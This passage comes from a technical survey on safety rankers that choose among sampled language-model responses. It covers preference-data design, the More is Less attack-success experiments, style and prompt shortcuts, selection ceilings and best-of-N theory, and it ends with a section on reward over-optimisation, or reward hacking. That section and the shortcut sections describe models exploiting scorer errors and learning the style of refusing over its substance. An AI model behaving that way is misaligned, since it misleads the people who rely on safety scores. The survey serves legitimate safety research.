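Meta had taken a similar approach for its chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, which were sampled from two variants of the model at varying temperatures to make them as diverse as possible. Even so, annotators preferred a safe response to an unsafe one in only 18% of the safety pairs. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%.

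Meta could still use the other 82% of pairs because its annotators recorded which response they preferred and by how much, which a reward model can learn from. A ranker with only safe and unsafe labels would have to discard those pairs. But the preferences in close pairs were hard to learn. Meta's safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94% of safety pairs where they found one response significantly better, but on only 55% where they found the difference negligible or were unsure.

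### One model or several

Language models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier told responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart with 97.1% accuracy. Shuffling the words of each response barely reduced its accuracy, so word choice alone is largely enough to identify the model. When all the responses came from one model under different sampling settings, the classifier did only slightly better than chance. The survey of earlier work in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) also concludes that a model can often be identified from its text, although this does not always carry over between languages.

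A training pool that mixes responses from several models can reward a ranker for recognising which model wrote a response. Suppose model A's responses are safe 95% of the time and model B's 40% of the time, whatever the prompt. Both contribute equally to the pool, and each training pair takes one safe and one unsafe response at random. About 65% of the pairs then have a safe response from A and an unsafe one from B, 2% have the reverse, and in the remaining 33% both responses come from the same model. A ranker that always preferred A's style, and guessed when the styles matched, would be right 81% of the time without assessing safety. In live use, where all the candidates come from one model, it would be right 50% of the time.

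Pairing each safe response with an unsafe one from the same model removes this cue, because the two no longer differ in source.

#### The experiment in *More is Less*

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested whether mixing models harms safety training. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, and then trained copies of each with DPO on preference pairs from seven sources. Within the main experiment, the 10,000 prompts were always the same. To measure safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o score the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share that scored 5:

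| Source of the preferred and rejected responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over the model's own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
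| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% |
| Best and worst from all eleven models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |

A reward model selected the responses in the rows that mention best and worst. Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models, and pairs that set a stronger model's responses against the model's own gave some of the highest. The damage was specific to safety, since average scores on five standard benchmarks hardly depended on the source when Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison with general-purpose prompts. Repeating the safety experiment with prompts from another dataset showed the same overall pattern.

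The gap between the first three rows and the last is far too large to be noise, but style may not explain all of it. In those three rows, a response counted as preferred because of its source, and no reward model checked that it was safer than the model's own. All six models had already been fine-tuned for safety, so some of the rejected responses were probably refusals, and training on such pairs pushes the model away from refusing.

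Comparing the last row with the two mixed pools is fairer, because a reward model picked the responses in all three. The difference is smaller here, with averages of 14% for self-generated pairs, 22% for the pool of eleven models and 28% for the pool of six. With 100 test requests, a rate of 30% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the gaps for some individual models are too small to tell us much.

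#### Separability and the failed controls

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcuts. As evidence, they trained a linear classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote one set and the model wrote the other, the classifier's scores clustered near 1 and 0 with almost no overlap, and the DPO training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the model wrote both sets, the scores overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

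Wang and colleagues then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for each combination of model and source. Attack success was lowest at moderate separability, which is similar to the finding in the studies of reward gaps that moderate gaps work best. They argue that very easy pairs let the model rely on style, while very hard ones provide too weak a safety signal.

This is a correlation. A classifier could also separate the responses easily because one set is plainly harmful and the other isn't, and that difference would be a good training signal. High separability is therefore a reason to look for shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

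Looking for them turned out to be difficult. Wang and colleagues took the pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses, which had led to an attack success rate of 51%, and removed one difference at a time:

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Equal average length | 49% |
| Formatting debris removed, such as speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Equal relevance to the prompt, as rated by GPT-4 | 53% |

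Equalising the responses' length, format or relevance did not make the model clearly safer, and the paper concludes that more complex factors are at work. One may be word choice, which is a good indicator of which model wrote a response even after the words are shuffled. None of the three controls would remove it. Another may be the labels, which were not checked. If many of the rejected responses were refusals, the controls would not fix that problem either.

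#### The keyword measure disagrees

Wang and colleagues also report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a phrase from a list of stock refusals. The sources rank differently on this measure. For Mistral v0.3, attack success is 68% after training on self-generated pairs but only 12% after training on the pool of eleven models. Attack success is lower with the pool for five of the six models and tied for Llama 3.1 8B.

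The two measures probably disagree because a phrase list misses unusual refusals. In one example, a model trained on its own responses declined a hacking request by saying the instruction was not appropriate for the platform. The model trained on the large pool began its refusal with "Sorry, but I can't", which a phrase list catches easily. GPT-4o rated both as more or less refusals, with scores of 1 and 2.

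GPT-4o is the more relevant measure here, since a harmless response without an apology is still harmless. Apologies may sway GPT-4o too, but that should favour the models that use stock refusals, so it cannot easily explain why self-generated pairs did better. On average, the models trained on the large pool used refusal phrases more often but also complied fully more often. They may have learned the style of refusing better than the substance, though the paper does not test this directly.

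#### Does the result apply to rankers?

*More is Less* trained generators, which differ from safety rankers in relevant ways. The argument about shortcuts still applies to rankers fairly well, because both are trained with the same pairwise loss and can reduce it by recognising who wrote a response.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that a model learns poorly from examples that don't match its own abilities and habits. This part of their explanation applies less well to a ranker, because a ranker never has to write a response. The mismatch isn't a problem as long as the ranker can still judge the responses it will see in use.

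Even for generators, self-generated data is not always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that candidates from a more distant model improved Zephyr 7B's performance in general preference training. It analyzes the effects of the candidates' diversity and quality separately from whether the current model produced them.

There is some evidence on reward models, which are closer to rankers. Meta mixed its own data for *Llama 2* with public preference datasets containing responses from many sources. It saw no harm to its reward models and kept the public data, partly in the hope of better generalisation, but it gives no figures for this comparison. For rankers, it seems safest to avoid data in which the source predicts the label, but there is no good evidence against using several sources in itself.

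### When the prompt predicts the label

A pointwise ranker can also lower its loss by recognising prompts that tend to get harmful responses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, measured how well the prompt alone predicts the label in two of the datasets described above.

The method uses embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text, from four existing models. A simple scorer compares a new text with the average safe and the average unsafe training example. The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe item scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with 0.5 for guessing. The ranges cover the four embedding models:

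| Dataset | Prompt only, all data | Prompt only, matched data | Response only, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.68–0.73 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.59–0.62 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.74–0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67–0.74 |

In the matched data, every prompt has both safe and unsafe responses, so recognising the prompt helps little or not at all. A scorer that was not given the response did better on the full datasets than a scorer given only the response did on the matched data. Someone who tested a ranker on the full data could easily mistake its ability to recognise prompts for an ability to judge safety. Keeping the training and test prompts separate, as Kadadekar did throughout, does not prevent this, because the test prompts still resemble the training prompts.

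Listwise training avoids the problem because all the candidates in a list answer the same prompt. The responses in each of SRR's test pairs also answer the same prompt, so prompt recognition did not inflate the 88–90% accuracy.

Matching excludes most of the data, however. Kadadekar's counts imply that only about 39% of BeaverTails responses belong to prompts with both labels, and that only about 14% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response. The second figure is close to the 18% for Llama 2.

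Naturally sampled pairs also contain stylistic cues, but these seem much weaker than those in steered data. Response length alone had an AUC of 0.53 on the matched BeaverTails data and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and a set of twelve surface features reached 0.56 and 0.64. Only 5% of the safe BeaverTails responses and 3% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF opened with a standard refusal, and removing them hardly changed the results.

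The pairs are also harder to tell apart. A trained linear classifier reached at most 0.70 on BeaverTails and 0.84 on PKU-SafeRLHF. SRR's 88–90% is not directly comparable because it uses a different method and different models, but easier pairs may explain part of its success.

The same study shows why unsafe examples are necessary. Some detectors use only safe data, scoring a response by its similarity to the average safe response. On the matched data, this method had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.55, which is close to chance. Safe and unsafe responses to the same questions share a topic, so their averages point in almost the same direction, and an unsafe response can easily be closer to the safe average than a safe one is. Safe examples alone show where safe responses lie, but not which direction leads away from unsafe ones.

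Subtracting the average of an unlabelled sample can supply the missing direction only if enough of the sample is unsafe. When only 5% of the sample was unsafe, the AUC on BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF fell back to between 0.48 and 0.53. Using labelled unsafe responses from other prompts, about 100 for BeaverTails and 634 for PKU-SafeRLHF, raised it to between 0.57 and 0.69. A small number of labelled unsafe responses can therefore help more than a large unlabelled sample from a mostly safe generator.

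### When the generator changes

Even a ranker trained on well-matched pairs learns from the responses of a particular model. When developers update that model, the new version may write differently. Zhao calls the difference between the ranker's accuracy on the old and new models' responses a reward-model generalization gap. It appears when the new model produces styles, lengths or formats that were rare in the training data.

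A ranker that relies on a shortcut can become much less accurate when the generator changes. Suppose safe responses never open with "Sure", but 95% of the old generator's harmful responses do. A ranker that treats "Sure" as the only sign of harm, and guesses when neither response opens with it, correctly ranks 97.5% of pairs containing one safe and one harmful response. If an update to the generator lowers the share of harmful responses that open with "Sure" to 10%, the ranker's accuracy falls to 55%, although the new responses may be just as harmful.

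Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the problem more generally. Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the reward model settings with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the old generator, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ the best settings for pairs from the new one. By definition,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \ge L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

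Once the generator has changed, a reward model is generally not as accurate on the new generator's responses as on the old one's, and more data from the old generator does not close the gap. This is because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training makes it most accurate where the data is densest. A model that could represent human judgement exactly, and had learned to do so, would not lose accuracy when the generator changed.

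Their remedy reuses the old labels but gives more weight to pairs that the new generator would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a generator gives response $y$ to the prompt. In a summarisation task with a 1B model, ordinary reinforcement learning won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries, and two rounds of reweighting raised this to 73.6%.

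The reweighting may account for only part of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed a penalty that keeps the generator close to an earlier version of itself. In a single run of each variant, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable, which makes most of them nearly equal. Reweighting is further limited for a safety ranker because, if the new generator produces a kind of harmful response that is absent from the old data, there are no examples of it to give more weight.

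Collecting new data is more reliable. Meta gathered preferences for *Llama 2* every week and included responses from the latest version before each new round of training, because it found that reward model accuracy can degrade quickly otherwise.

The results in *PKU-SafeRLHF* are weak evidence of the same effect. Ji, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned three generations of Alpaca on BeaverTails, whose responses all came from the first generation. The fine-tuned model won 84% of harmlessness comparisons for that generation, but only 64% and 77% for the second and third. With the newer data, which has responses from all three, it won 87%, 94% and 93%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and annotation, which could explain much of the gap in results.

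SRR has an additional problem because it takes the generator's hidden states as input. Updating the generator changes the vectors it produces for the same sentence, so the ranker's input changes even if the generator's responses don't. A reward model that reads text doesn't have this problem. Developers could keep a copy of the old generator to compute hidden states, but that means running a second large model. Retraining the small ranker is probably easier, although someone still has to collect and label new responses.

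Changing the sampling temperature can make a ranker less reliable even when the generator stays the same. In experiments on reasoning questions, *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) found that a higher temperature produced more wrong answers of rare kinds, which reward models struggled to tell from correct ones. If the same is true of harmful responses, a developer who raises the temperature in live use to get more varied candidates should also train the ranker on candidates sampled at that temperature.

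## What a ranker can gain from a given pool

A ranker can only return responses that the generator sampled, however well developers train it. This limits how much ranking can improve safety, and the limit depends on how often the generator responds safely and how much that rate varies between prompts.

### The selection ceiling

The ranker's accuracy matters only in mixed pools. Let $a$ be the share of mixed pools in which the ranker puts a safe response first. Then

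$$P(\text{safe response chosen}) = P(\text{all safe}) + a\,P(\text{mixed})$$

A perfect ranker has $a = 1$, and the right-hand side becomes the probability that the pool contains at least one safe response. This is the selection ceiling. For one prompt with safe rate $p$ and $N$ independent samples, it is

$$P(\text{at least one safe}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Independence is a reasonable assumption for repeated samples from the same prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five runs in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. Each problem's success rate varied between runs barely more than expected by chance, so the underlying rate seems to be nearly fixed.

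The fair comparison for a ranker is a random pick from the same pool. If a random pick from a mixed pool is safe with probability $a_0$, the ranker's gain over random picking is

$$\text{gain} = (a - a_0)\,P(\text{mixed})$$

The value of $a$ can differ a lot from a ranker's accuracy on pairs, which is what the main SRR experiments measured. To pick the only safe response in a pool of ten, a ranker has to score it above nine unsafe ones. If the scores of safe and unsafe responses follow bell curves of equal width, a ranker that orders 88% of pairs correctly would pick the safe response in about 56% of such pools. With nine safe responses and one unsafe one, the same ranker would pick a safe response more than 99% of the time.

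### A worked example

Suppose that a generator under attack has an average safe rate of 0.2 and the system samples ten responses per prompt. The ceiling could be anywhere from 20% to 89%, depending on how that average is spread over the prompts. The last column assumes that the ranker picks a safe response in 90% of mixed pools:

| Safe rates of the prompts | All safe | Mixed | At least one safe | Safe response chosen |
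|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every prompt | 0% | 89% | 89% | 80% |
| Varying as Beta(0.2, 0.8) | 3% | 43% | 46% | 42% |
| 1 for a fifth of prompts, 0 for the rest | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The beta distribution in the second row is a standard way to describe rates that vary between 0 and 1. With these parameters, about 59% of prompts have a safe rate below 0.1 and about 4% have one above 0.9. The chance that none of the ten responses is safe is

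$$\prod_{j=0}^{9} \frac{0.8 + j}{1 + j} \approx 0.54$$

In the third row, the ranker makes no difference at all, and neither would a perfect one.

Putting the average safe rate into $1 - (1-p)^N$ overstates the ceiling whenever safe rates differ between prompts, as Bay and Yearick prove. The curve $(1-p)^N$ is convex, so its average over many prompts is higher than its value at the average safe rate. Extra samples add little for prompts that nearly always get a safe response, while prompts that almost never get one would need far more than ten samples.

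Variation between prompts also makes larger pools less useful:

| Samples per prompt | Ceiling if every prompt has a safe rate of 0.2 | Ceiling with Beta(0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 46% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78% |

In the beta case, the share of pools without a safe response shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.2}$, so halving that share requires 32 times as many samples.

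This much variation is realistic, at least for mathematics. Under Beta(0.2, 0.8), the verdicts on two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. Bay and Yearick measured correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks. The evidence on safety is less clear. In Larsen's tests, 77% of harmful prompts had unanimous labels. Strong variation between prompts could explain this figure, but so could a generator with a safe rate of 0.95 on every prompt.

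### What the live results for SRR show

In the live tests in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, the protected model generated its own candidates. The baseline is the model's single most probable answer. The table gives the share of safe responses:

| Benchmark | Generator | Most probable answer | Chosen by SRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen | 82.5% | 83.2% |
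| HarmBench | Mistral | 54.4% | 63.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Qwen | 16.3% | 38.8% |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| SorryBench | Qwen | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| SorryBench | Mistral | 46.2% | 67.2% |

The ranker's gains range from almost nothing to over 20 percentage points. Qwen's percentages on HarmBench are consistent with an increase from 118 to 119 safe responses out of 143. On JailbreakBench, they are consistent with an increase from 13 to 31 out of 80.

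The HarmBench result could equally reflect a poor ranker or pools that lacked safe responses. Suppose 80% of Qwen's pools contained only safe responses, 3.2% were mixed and 16.8% contained only unsafe ones. A perfect ranker would then return a safe response 83.2% of the time, which is the reported figure. Suppose instead that 60% were all safe, 29% were mixed and 11% were all unsafe. A ranker that chose a safe response in 80% of the mixed pools would also reach 83.2%, even though a random pick might do nearly as well. Developers should look for more varied candidates in the first case and a better ranker in the second.

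Du and colleagues don't report what the pools contained or how many candidates they had in these tests, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations. But on JailbreakBench, at least 38.8% of Qwen's pools must have contained a safe response. If the most probable answer was about as safe as a typical sample, at least 22.5% of the pools must have contained both safe and unsafe responses. We can infer almost nothing about the pools from the one-prompt gain on HarmBench.

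The baseline is the model's most probable answer, which may be more or less safe than a random sample, so switching to random samples could change the safe rate even without ranking. A random pick from each pool would have been a cleaner baseline.

In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found that selection methods returned harmful responses more often when given inputs that made the candidate pools more uniform. Those inputs also pushed the models towards harmful content, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of uniformity.

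### Studies that measure the pool separately

Results from software repair show how informative the missing numbers would be. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano attempt 500 repairs eight times each. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 79.0%. A selector without access to the final tests reached 76.4%, so a better selector could gain at most 2.6 points from the same pool. Of the tasks the selector failed, 89% had no correct repair in the pool.

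Pools from another generator, Qwen3.6-27B, had almost the same ceiling, 79.2%, but selection reached only 67.0%, so better selection could have gained up to 12.2 points. Letting the selector consult the code repository raised the score to 69.6% without changing the candidates. Someone who saw only the final scores of 76.4% and 67.0% might well conclude that the second generator produced worse pools.

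A selector can also do badly because good candidates are rare within each pool. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click on a screen, with eight samples per item. Pools were mixed in 23.1% of cases, and a perfect selector would have improved on the models' default answers by 5.1 to 11.0 points. The selection rule used, which picks the most central of the proposed locations, changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points. When the default answer was wrong but the pool contained a correct one, often only one or two of the eight locations were correct, and the rule tends to pick a location close to most of the others. A safety ranker doesn't have to follow the majority, but it still has to recognise one safe response among many unsafe ones.

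A selector that usually finds a good candidate when the pool contains one may still do little better than a random pick. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about tables of data. In 263 selection decisions, the pool contained a correct answer 77.6% of the time, and the selector found it in 86.3% of those cases, so its overall accuracy was 66.9%. A random pick would have been correct 62.9% of the time, or in 81% of the cases where a correct answer was available, so many of the pools must have been mostly or entirely correct. The selector achieved only about 27% of the possible improvement over random picking, although this figure counts cases where it rejected the whole pool as failures.

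For SRR, it would be enough to report the shares of all-safe, mixed and all-unsafe pools, along with how often a random pick is safe. This requires labelling every candidate instead of just the chosen one, which takes more work but no new method.

### Gains on mathematics, code and function calls

The closest comparison for SRR is the correctness ranker of Zhang and colleagues, which chose from ten candidates in each of these tests:

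| Generator | Task | First sample | Beam search | Listwise ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 25.1% | 40.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 41.9% | 42.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Function calls | 10.6% | 27.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 68.7% | 67.9% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 60.6% | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Function calls | 57.0% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
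| Qwen2.5 32B | Mathematics | 75.9% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Code | 68.2% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Function calls | 65.2% | 70.6% | 72.8% |

The ranker beats the first sample in every row, but this comparison overstates its benefit because a sampling temperature of 1.5 can make each candidate worse as well as more varied. Beam search avoids random sampling by extending several of the most probable partial answers and keeping the best. For Llama on mathematics, the ranker gains 21 points over the first sample but only 6 over beam search. For Qwen2.5 7B on the same problems, the two baselines are almost equal, so the high temperature probably did little harm there.

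Some of the gain also comes simply from having several candidates. Choosing Llama's most common answer to each mathematics problem gave the right answer 44.9% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points less often than the ranker's choice. Voting this way didn't help on code, where two correct programs are rarely identical, so the ranker's advantage there is better evidence that it recognises good answers.

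Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of candidates they gave the ranker. Llama's performance rose on all three tasks as the number increased, a pattern they call a scaling law for rankers. Over the range they tested, the benefit of finding more correct answers evidently outweighed any extra ranking errors.

It would be risky to expect the same growth for safety. Doubling the pool from $N$ to $2N$ raises the ceiling for one prompt by

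$$(1-p)^N\left[1 - (1-p)^N\right]$$

Doubling the pool from $N$ to $2N$ samples raises the chance of having a safe response by at most 25 percentage points. The gain is largest when the first $N$ samples have a one-half chance of containing no safe response. With ten samples, that happens at a safe rate of about 7%. A prompt with a safe rate of 50% gains only 0.1 points from ten more samples, and a prompt with a safe rate of zero gains nothing. The ceiling therefore rises substantially only if safe responses are uncommon but possible on many prompts. It can stay nearly flat on other tasks too. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues doubled their pools from 8 to 16 attempts, the ceiling rose only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

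### What coverage theory implies for rare safe responses

The calculations so far treat the ranker's accuracy as given. Coverage theory links it to the generator, by asking how accurate a scorer must be when good responses are rare. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the generator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a better model $\pi^*$ whose performance the system should match. They define the coverage coefficient for a prompt $x$ as

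$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is large when the better model often gives responses that the generator rarely gives.

For safety, the natural choice of $\pi^*$ is the generator with its unsafe responses removed. The probabilities of the remaining responses must sum to 1 instead of the safe rate $p$, so each response becomes $1/p$ times as likely, and the coefficient $C$ is $1/p$. This is 5 when $p = 0.2$ and 100 when $p = 0.01$. No other model that always responds safely has a lower coefficient.

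The second ingredient is the scorer's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards over the generator's own responses. The results concern the shortfall, meaning how much lower the average true reward is than it would be with $\pi^*$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, they are:

| Method | Assumption about coverage | Shortfall |
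|---|---|---|
| Any method that only samples and scores | Average ratio $C$ | At least $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in the worst case |
| Best-of-N with the best choice of $N$ | Average ratio $C$ | At most $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$ |
| Best-of-N with the best choice of $N$ | No response has a ratio above $C_\infty$ | At most $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Inference-time pessimism, tuned | Average ratio $C$ | At most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ |

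Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which samples higher-scoring responses more often but limits how far it moves from the generator. In the general case, it has a better guarantee than best-of-N, and they prove that the best-of-N guarantee cannot be improved.

This disadvantage disappears when a response is simply safe or unsafe. The ratio is $1/p$ for every safe response, so the average and the maximum are equal, and the stronger guarantee for best-of-N applies. The shortfall is then at most about

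$$e^{-pN} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term bounds the chance that the pool has no safe response, and the second accounts for scoring errors, whose effect can grow with $N$. Huang and colleagues found that the two methods often performed about equally in experiments where answers were either right or wrong, and they suggest this as the reason.

The theory's guarantee is weaker when safe responses are rare. With the best choice of $N$, it scales as $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/p}$, so if the safe rate falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the squared error must be 20 times smaller to give the same guarantee. This is because the error is averaged over typical responses, few of which are safe. Suppose a scorer gives every response a score of 0, when safe responses deserve a 1. At a safe rate of 0.01, its mean squared error is only 0.01, but it cannot tell safe responses from unsafe ones. The guarantee correctly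 becomes worthless, since $\sqrt{0.01/0.01} = 1$.

#### The 2026 reassessment

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward is often the wrong goal because many reward models are trained only on comparisons between responses, so the exact size of their scores means little. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate, how often the chosen response beats an ordinary sample from the generator, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks two random responses in the wrong order.

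Under these assumptions, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. For any method, there are cases where the shortfall in win rate is at least about

$$\min_M \left\{ M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M \right\}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is the pairwise error and $\mathcal{E}_M$ measures how much of $\pi^*$ remains out of reach when no response may become more than $M$ times as likely as under the generator. Best-of-N nearly matches this. The earlier finding that it was suboptimal therefore depends on the choice of goal and error measure. The two analyses agree when all the rewards and scores have only two values.

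For safety, the second term has a simple form, because the ratio is $1/p$ for every safe response:

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \max(0,\; 1 - Mp)$$

At a safe rate of 0.01, it reaches zero only at $M = 100$. Best-of-N can make any given response at most $N$ times as likely, so ten samples can raise the chance of a safe response from 1% to at most 10% (9.6% when calculated exactly). Sriraman and Block also prove that, even with a perfect scorer, some cases require roughly $M$ samples from any method that can only sample and score.

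The pairwise error is awkward to apply to a ranker like SRR. Two safe responses have the same true value, so if the ranker scores them differently, the measure counts half an error, even though either response would be acceptable. At a safe rate of 0.01, both responses have the same verdict in about 98% of random pairs, so a ranker that separated every safe response from every unsafe one could still have an error of about 0.49. To use the theory for safety, one would first have to reduce the ranker's scores to two levels.

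Both analyses look at one prompt at a time. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) averages over prompts, assuming a scorer that makes no errors. Applied to safety, its result implies that when $N$ is six times $M$, the average shortfall exceeds the share of prompts with a safe rate of $1/M$ or less by at most 5 percentage points, provided that share is no more than half. Prompts where safe responses are very rare therefore limit the whole system, as in the worked example.

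### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

Researchers often measure the effect of best-of-N by the KL divergence between its output and the generator's. A common formula for it is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by score and let $u$ be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample has a uniformly distributed position. The best of $N$ samples is below position $u$ only if all $N$ are, which has probability $u^N$, so its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is then

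$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For ten samples, this is 1.40.

The calculation assumes that each individual response has a negligible probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. Its simplest example is a generator with two equally likely responses. The best of ten samples is almost always the better response, and the divergence is 0.69, about half of what the formula gives. The divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, however many samples the system draws.

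Duplicates lower the true divergence because a second copy of a response gives the ranker nothing new to choose. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most $2N(N-1)$ times the probability that two samples are identical, so the formula is nearly exact when identical samples are very rare. If the generator gives one stock refusal 30% of the time and the ranker always prefers it, the divergence levels off at $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.20, as $N$ grows.

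Long responses seldom match word for word, so the formula may be quite accurate for the text while greatly overstating the change in safety. If a ranker always ranks safe responses above unsafe ones and the generator's safe rate is 0.95, the divergence in safety verdicts cannot exceed $\log(1/0.95)$, or about 0.05. With ten samples, the divergence for the full text could still be close to 1.40. Nearly all of that divergence would then come from choosing among safe responses by length, tone or whatever else affects the ranker's scores.

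## Why a larger pool can lead to a worse choice

Adding candidates to a pool never lowers the selection ceiling, because it doesn't remove any safe responses. But a larger pool also contains more responses that the ranker misjudges. The system returns the response with the top score, so if the ranker overrates a single unsafe response by enough, the system will choose it over every safe one.

Whether this outweighs the higher ceiling depends on the scores at the very top, and accuracy on pairs says little about those. Take two rankers that each order 88% of safe–unsafe pairs correctly, which is about what SRR managed in its main tests. The prompt has a safe rate of 0.5, and all scores follow bell curves. With the first ranker, safe and unsafe scores are equally spread out. With the second, unsafe scores have twice the spread of safe ones, so a few of them land very high. The table gives the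 chance that the system returns an unsafe response:

| Candidates | Equal spread | Unsafe scores twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 6% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 68% |

The second ranker does best with a pool of roughly five to ten responses. Beyond that, every increase makes its choices worse, even though the pool almost certainly contains a safe response.

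### Reward over-optimisation

When the scores come from a reward model, this problem is known as reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. The classic measurements are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. The smaller models then picked the best of $n$ responses. As $n$ grew, the large model's score for the chosen response first rose and then fell, along the curve

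$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ output distribution and the generator's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it with up to 60,000 samples.

The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the score declines slowly as $n$ increases. If the peak comes at 100 samples, the formula implies that the whole gain is lost at about 5 million.

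Random scoring errors don't necessarily cause true quality to decline as the pool grows. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the chosen response's lead over the average score is then real and half is error. A larger pool widens the gap between the chosen response's score and its true quality, but it still increases the true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

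Later work has looked at how much selection a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate this to the number of comparisons $M$ used in training. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the improvement over the generator is at most

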